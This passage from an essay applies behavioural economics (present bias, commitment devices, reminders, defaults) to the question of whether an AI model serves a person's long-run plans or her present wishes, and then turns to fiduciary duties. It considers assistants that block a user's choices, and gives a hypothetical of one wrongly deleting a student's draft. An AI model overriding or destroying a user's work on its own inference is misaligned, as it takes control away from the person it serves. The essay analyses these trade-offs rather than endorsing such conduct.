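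Autonomy supports both the planner and the doer, though it is often cited on the doer's side. Bernheim and Taubinsky defend deference to people's informed choices partly on the principle that a person's own views about her life should come first because it is her life. This principle counts against an assistant that replaces her judgement with its own, but it doesn't determine which of her judgements the assistant should follow when they conflict. Someone who instructs an assistant to keep her off social media until noon is also exercising autonomy.

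A stronger argument is that external restraint can weaken a person's own methods of self-control. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a model, developed by Bernheim and co-authors, in which a quasi-hyperbolic person keeps to her standards by rewarding and punishing herself. After a lapse, she binges briefly and then returns to her original goals. The prospect of this temporary loss of self-control deters her from lapsing. An external commitment that limits what she can do after a lapse also limits these rewards and punishments, so it may leave her with less self-control overall.

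### What an assistant would do

The choice of target affects how forcefully an assistant should act. The assistant could comply with each request, remind the person of her plan, offer her a commitment, or block an option. The table compares these policies for two noiseless agents that both buy a gym membership and go home. One is the naive agent, and the other is the card-lover, which doesn't discount, gets 1 from owning the card and would lose 1 by exercising. The commitment is a contract that binds the agent to exercise and subtracts 0.5 from the agent's total. The figures are undiscounted totals, so they measure success by the long-run criterion.

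| The assistant | Naive agent | Card-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | −1 | 1 |
| Reminds the agent on the day | −1 | 1 |
| Offers the contract at the time of purchase | −1 | 1 |
| Offers it with an accurate forecast, which the agent believes | 12.5 | 1 |
| Blocks members from leaving without exercising | 13 | 0 |

A reminder doesn't help here because the naive agent hasn't forgotten its plan. Real people do forget, and Ericson and Laibson think that forgetting may explain part of what looks like procrastination. At a financial education seminar, almost all the employees who weren't yet in the retirement plan said they would join, but only 14% did. In such cases employees tended to act almost immediately or not at all. Longer deadlines can also reduce the number of people who finish a task, an effect that forgetting can produce but present bias shouldn't. Reminding someone is the least controversial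 policy because it leaves the decision to the doer, but it works only if she had forgotten the plan.

The contract alone fails because the naive agent turns it down, just as most people in experiments turn down commitment when they have to pay for it. Ericson and Laibson describe an exception in a study of rickshaw drivers in India. About a third of the drivers gave up roughly 10% of their daily income for a week so that payments they could have received unconditionally would depend on passing a sobriety test.

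The difference in the table comes from adding a forecast. Once the assistant tells the naive agent that it will go home, the agent values the contract as a sophisticated agent would. An assistant with records of someone's past behaviour may be well placed to make such forecasts, but the person has to believe them, and experience alone often fails to convince people. Ericson and Laibson describe a study in which students said when they should ideally start preparing for an exam and when they expected to start. They expected to start about 2.5 days later than the ideal, and actually started about 2 days after that. A believable forecast could correct the 2-day delay they hadn't foreseen. They already knew about the other 2.5 days, so they would need some other reason to start earlier, such as a commitment.

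By the long-run criterion, blocking is the best option for the naive agent and the worst for the card-lover. By the preferences of the doer, the self at the gym, blocking leaves each agent worse off by 1 and has no benefit. No amount of evidence that the agent is naive would change this, so an assistant that served only the doer would never block an exit.

Blocking an option at the person's own request, however, may help even someone who would have resisted that option. Ericson and Laibson describe an experiment by Séverine Toussaert in which people could earn money by doing a task or give in and read a story. About a third preferred to have the story option removed, although most participants predicted they would do the task anyway. People who kept the option of reading the story did worse on the task. An assistant that judged blocking only by whether it changed people's choices would miss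 this benefit.

A default is stronger than a reminder but weaker than a block. With automatic enrolment, about 90% of employees are in their firm's retirement plan after a year, compared with about 40% when they have to sign up themselves. Employees can still leave, so the doer makes the final choice, but leaving now takes a small effort and joining takes none. A default is a good choice when an assistant's evidence suggests that the plan is probably right but the assistant should remain easy to overrule.

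### Indulging a bias or correcting one that isn't there

An assistant will sometimes correct people who have no bias if it favours the planner, or indulge people who are biased if it favours the doer. We can compare the worst harm each mistake can do for a single task that takes effort c now and brings a benefit b later, with δ = 1. The task is worth doing by the long-run criterion if b > c, but a present-biased person skips it if βb < c.

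She therefore skips a worthwhile task only if b lies between c and c/β. If she is allowed to skip it, she loses b − c, which is at most c(1/β − 1). A person without present bias skips the task only if b is less than c, and forcing her to do it makes her worse off by c − b, which could be as much as c if the task has no benefit.

| β | Most that indulging a lapse can cost | Most that a wrong correction can cost |
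|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.18c | c |
| 0.67 | 0.49c | c |
| 0.5 | c | c |
| 0.4 | 1.5c | c |

At β = 0.85, which is typical of experiments with short unpleasant tasks, the loss from indulging a lapse can be less than a fifth of the effort involved. An assistant that isn't sure why someone has skipped such a task should usually let her. The case for intervening is stronger if β is below 0.5, as some studies of job search and health suggest, or if the lapses accumulate. O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive procrastinator with β = 0.99 loses almost nothing from any one delay but a great deal over a year.

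The probability of each mistake matters as well as its size. In the gym example, blocking leaves the naive agent 14 better off than complying would, and the card-lover 1 worse off. By the long-run criterion, blocking is worthwhile if the chance that the agent is naive is above 1 in 15. This threshold depends on which other explanations the assistant considers. A naive agent with rewards of 1 for buying, 5 for exercising and −12 a step later also buys and goes home, but blocking would leave it 7 worse off. If this were the only alternative to the original naive agent, the probability of the original would have to be above 1 in 3. Some reward functions that fit the same behaviour are even more extreme, so the calculation is no more reliable than the assistant's prior over them.

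Inferring the wrong bias can do more damage than missing the bias altogether. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and then loses sleep and misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, but an assistant that attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

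The assistant can't tell from the person's protests which mistake it is making, because a naive agent and someone who loves cards will both demand to leave the gym. It has to ask the person beforehand. If the assistant never lets anyone leave, it also can't find out who would have stayed.

For these reasons, combining forecasts with voluntary commitments seems the best starting point when the assistant is unsure. It gives a naive person who believes the forecast most of the benefit, leaves the card-lover no worse off, and shows the assistant which of the two it is dealing with. It does little for a naive person who refuses to believe the forecast. Overriding her would require an open decision to put her plans above her present wishes.

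### Assistants with duties of loyalty

An assistant may also have its operator's interests to serve. A company that makes money from clicks and purchases will tend to earn more from the doer than from the planner. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) proposes a way to design systems for operators that have fiduciary duties. A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the people who rely on them. The law imposes these duties because a fiduciary holds power over those people, and because no contract could specify in advance everything the fiduciary should do.

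Both reasons apply to many AI systems. Benthall and Shekman note that most users don't read the contracts they accept, and that a system trained to maximise clicks on advertisements can learn to present choices in ways that produce uninformed consent. In their procedure, a designer establishes the system's context, identifies whom it serves, and assesses those people's best interests. Loyalty then means aligning the system with these interests, and care means following the field's standards of good practice. They take no position on which systems the law should hold to these duties.

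A duty of loyalty would stop an assistant from siding with the doer just because impulsive purchases are more profitable. It wouldn't settle the conflict between planner and doer, because the designer would still have to decide what the person's best interests are. Existing law can support either self. Benthall and Shekman list carrying out a client's instructions well among an investment adviser's duties of loyalty, and investing prudently among the duties of care. These duties conflict when a client wants to cash in her pension for a holiday.

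Under trust law, a trustee doesn't have to treat all beneficiaries equally, but must not let self-interest or favouritism influence the balance between them. Benthall and Shekman discuss this duty of impartiality for systems that serve several people, but it could also apply to one person's successive selves. An assistant could give more weight to the planner on pensions and to the doer on what to watch tonight, as long as it didn't do so to earn a commission.

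They also cite duties that Anthony Aguirre and co-authors have suggested for assistants such as Siri and Alexa, including having transparent objectives and asking users for adequate input. A gym assistant could meet both by telling the member that it prioritizes what she wanted when she joined, and by asking her ahead of time when she would want it to let her go home.
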